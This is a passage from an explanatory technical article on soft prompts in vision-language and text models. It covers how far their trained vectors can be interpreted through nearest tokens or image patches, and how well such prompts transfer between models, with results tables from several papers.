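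The researchers compared positions on nine of the datasets. Vectors between the picture and the query scored 12.4, vectors before both scored 9.6, and the model without vectors scored 8.9. Their explanation is that vectors in the middle can use information from the picture, while vectors at the very beginning have no earlier context.

These scores depend heavily on chance. One of the nine datasets stayed near zero throughout. On the other eight, the main run averaged 14.0, compared with 10.0 without vectors. Retraining the prompts with two other random seeds gave averages of only 9.8 and 10.2. Any interpretation of the main run's vectors therefore rests on a run that may have been unusually lucky.

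Position mattered even more in π0.5, a model that controls a robot. Without a soft prompt, it succeeded in 5.0% of attempts to move an object from a counter to a cabinet. The success rate was 1.7% with vectors only among the picture and text inputs, but adding vectors to the input of the module that produces the movements gave 23.3%. That module has no vocabulary, so the vectors there can't be interpreted by finding their nearest words.

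### Image patches as neighbours

The researchers looked for each vector's nearest neighbours among both text tokens and image patches. When they removed the class name from the query, so that the vectors had to indicate what to find, the nearest patches showed the target object. When they kept the class name, the vectors did not resemble patches of the object, and the researchers concluded that the vectors acted as general instructions for detection.

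This makes sense, since adding information that the query already contains would do little to improve performance in training. But the evidence for general instructions is mostly indirect. A vector that doesn't resemble the object could encode many other things, and the nearest text tokens do little to show what it encodes, because they stayed close to the starting token, a single space.

The researchers also replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch. Their detailed results do not support their claim that this keeps most of the improvement. The table leaves out the dataset where every score was zero.

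| Dataset | No vectors | Trained vectors | Nearest text tokens | Nearest patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports from the air | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Sports actions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Document elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Industrial defects | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Objects in FLIR camera images | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| Defects in wood | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
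| Plants and animals | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 10.0 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 6.0 |

Text tokens kept about a third of the improvement on the six datasets where they helped, and less over all eight. With patches, the model produced no usable answers on three datasets. On the other five, patches and text tokens scored almost the same. This suggests that the small remaining benefit may not depend on what the replacement means, and almost any extra vector in that position might help a little. Testing the original space token or a random word would help determine whether this is true.

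The replacement experiment used only vectors trained with the class names in the query, so it did not test the most striking reading, in which the nearest patches show the object. Replacing vectors trained without the class names with their nearest patches would test whether a picture of the object can serve the same function as the vector.

### Why the reading seems to work better than for text

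Nearest words failed much more clearly in a text-only experiment. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues trained five vectors for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth. BERT completed 48.3% of the facts correctly with the vectors, but only 1.2% when they replaced each vector with its nearest word.

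Much of this difference comes from the rest of the prompt. BERT received only the person's name, the vectors and a blank, so without the vectors it had no indication of what to predict. Qwen's query still named the objects after the replacement, so the model could score 10.0 from the query alone. Compared with the score from the rest of the prompt alone, the nearest words recovered little in either model.

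The reading with patches has an advantage when a vector has to represent a missing object, because pictures of that object may be better reference points than any single word. A vision-language model can use many inputs outside its vocabulary because it learns to process the varied vectors that its image encoder produces. Text-only models have no comparable set of examples.

The prompts were also much shorter than the wayward ones. Khashabi and colleagues could not make prompts of four vectors closely match an arbitrary text without losing accuracy, so a prompt of one to three vectors may be less able to resemble text unrelated to its function. No experiment has separated the effect of prompt length from the effect of using pictures.

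### Asking in the right context

Detection training also makes it harder to ask Qwen about its vectors. When the researchers asked about the vectors alone, the model usually described the space token the vectors had started from. When they added a picture and the usual query, it tended to detect objects instead of answering. So they asked it to describe the objects first, and used those descriptions to write a text prompt.

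A smaller experiment used the 2-billion-weight Qwen3-VL without pictures. The researchers trained four separate prompts of ten vectors each to make the model add or multiply the numbers that followed, without any written instruction. The model gave the exact answer in 86% to 100% of new cases. But the nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol for both tasks.

When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When the question also included numbers, as in training, it often named the right operation. For one addition prompt, it described the task as finding the sum of 53 and 93. The numbers don't indicate whether to add or multiply them, so that information must have come from the vectors. However, the model often described one-digit addition as continuing a sequence, even though it added the numbers correctly 96% of the time.

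### Tied and untied tables

Models with tied tables use one vector as a word's input row and its output row, while models with untied tables have a separate vector for each. If a new word occurs in training both as an input and as an answer, the gradient for a tied vector *e* is

∂L/∂*e* = ∂L/∂*e*_in + ∂L/∂*e*_out

where L is the loss, *e*_in is the vector as an input and *e*_out is the same vector as an output row. Training on the word as an output can therefore change how the model reads it as an input. This may have happened with Studdiford and Misra's new nouns.

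When the input and output tables are untied, training the input row leaves the output row unchanged, so Africa and Holmes trained both. The two rows may also have different nearest neighbours, so a list of nearest words should be labelled with the table it comes from.

An extra output row can change the model's predictions even when the new word is absent from the prompt, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. If the new word gets probability *q*, the probability of every other token is multiplied by 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.01, for example, a token that had a probability of 50% now has 49.5%. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by preventing the model from generating the new word. The same restriction works with tied tables, because the program can use the new row as input and exclude it from the possible outputs.

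### Why the numbers don't carry over

A learned vector only works with the weights it was trained with. A model with longer or shorter embeddings can't accept it. Even when the lengths match, the same vector can have different meanings in two models.

Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and training finds a useful vector at (0.9, 0.1), close to "cat". A copy of the model with the two numbers in every embedding swapped, and the weights adjusted to match, gives the same answers to every text. But in the copy, "cat" is (0, 1) and "dog" is (1, 0), so (0.9, 0.1) is close to "dog". Nothing makes separately trained models arrange their numbers in the same order.

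A written description avoids this problem because each model looks up the words in its own embedding table, though other models may still respond to it differently.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested copying vectors directly between seven models whose embeddings all had 768 numbers. Accuracy on the facts was at most 5% between unrelated models, but about 40% between RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, and a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa. The smaller model's embeddings had probably started as copies of RoBERTa's, which would explain why the vectors still worked.

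Text prompts transferred better between models. The best text an automatic search found for BERT scored 50.1% on BERT. On RoBERTa it scored 32.3%, compared with 26.4% for handwritten prompts, but on GPT-2 it scored only 4.7%. Many of the prompts the search found were strings of odd words rather than clear descriptions. The ordinary word "lack", which Gemma gave as a synonym for its neologism, also shortened Gemini's answers.

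### Translating between embedding spaces

Although the numbers differ, two models may arrange words in similar ways relative to each other. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, used this to move soft prompts. They described a vector *v* by its cosine similarities to 8,192 tokens that both models have:

r(*v*) = (cos(*v*, *a*₁), …, cos(*v*, *a*₈₁₉₂))

where *a*₁ to *a*₈₁₉₂ are the tokens' embeddings. They then searched the second model's embedding space for a vector with a similar list and adjusted its scale. The search did not use any examples of the task. The table shows results for moving prompts from RoBERTa to BERT, again for completing facts.

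| Prompt given to BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa's vectors, copied directly | 0.1% |
| Nearest words to RoBERTa's vectors | 12.3% |
| Vectors matched by their similarities | 31.3% |
| Handwritten prompts | 30.6% |
| Vectors trained on BERT | 50.6% |

The similarities to thousands of words evidently preserve information that the single nearest word loses. In the other direction, matched vectors reached 17.7%, slightly less than the 20.5% for handwritten prompts. Prompts from the larger versions of both models usually transferred worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more equally good prompts, so each contains more detail specific to its model.

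Another approach is to learn a projection from one embedding space to the other. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can work, and *PromptEmbedder* (2026) relies on such a projection to connect two language models.

*Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) learned mappings between T5 models from the embeddings of shared words. On short film reviews, mapped prompts for the smaller T5 models scored 64.7%, compared with 59.2% without a prompt and 92.3% for prompts trained on those models. The models had to be limited to the permitted answers, because when they could write anything, they tended to give invalid answers and the mapped prompts scored zero. The mapping therefore preserved some information about the task but not the control over the form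 of the answer. Prompts trained for longer also transferred less reliably.

Further training can recover more of the accuracy lost when a prompt is copied between models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, trained prompts on a two-layer imitation of Llama 2 7B and copied them to the full model. On all four classification tasks, the full model did worse with the copied prompt than with no prompt. For film reviews, its accuracy was 55.3% with the copied prompt and 78.7% without one. The researchers then trained the copied vectors on the full model with a different, public set of film reviews, using the small model's responses as a guide, and accuracy rose to 90.0%. This is a practical way to reuse a prompt, but the final vectors come partly from the new training.

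Direct copying worked somewhat better from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the copied detection prompts raised the newer model's average score from 9.9 to 10.7, helping on 13 datasets and hurting on seven. This may be because the two models' embedding spaces are similar, or because an extra vector close to a space helps regardless of what it was trained to represent.

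The researchers also gave the newer model text prompts based on the older model's descriptions. The copied vectors scored higher than these prompts on 18 of 20 datasets, with an average of 11.6 compared with 9.3. The paper does not explain why the copied vectors average 11.6 here and 10.7 in the other comparison. The newer model scored 9.9 with class names alone, which is higher than its score with the text prompts, so a description may not help another model even if that model can read it.
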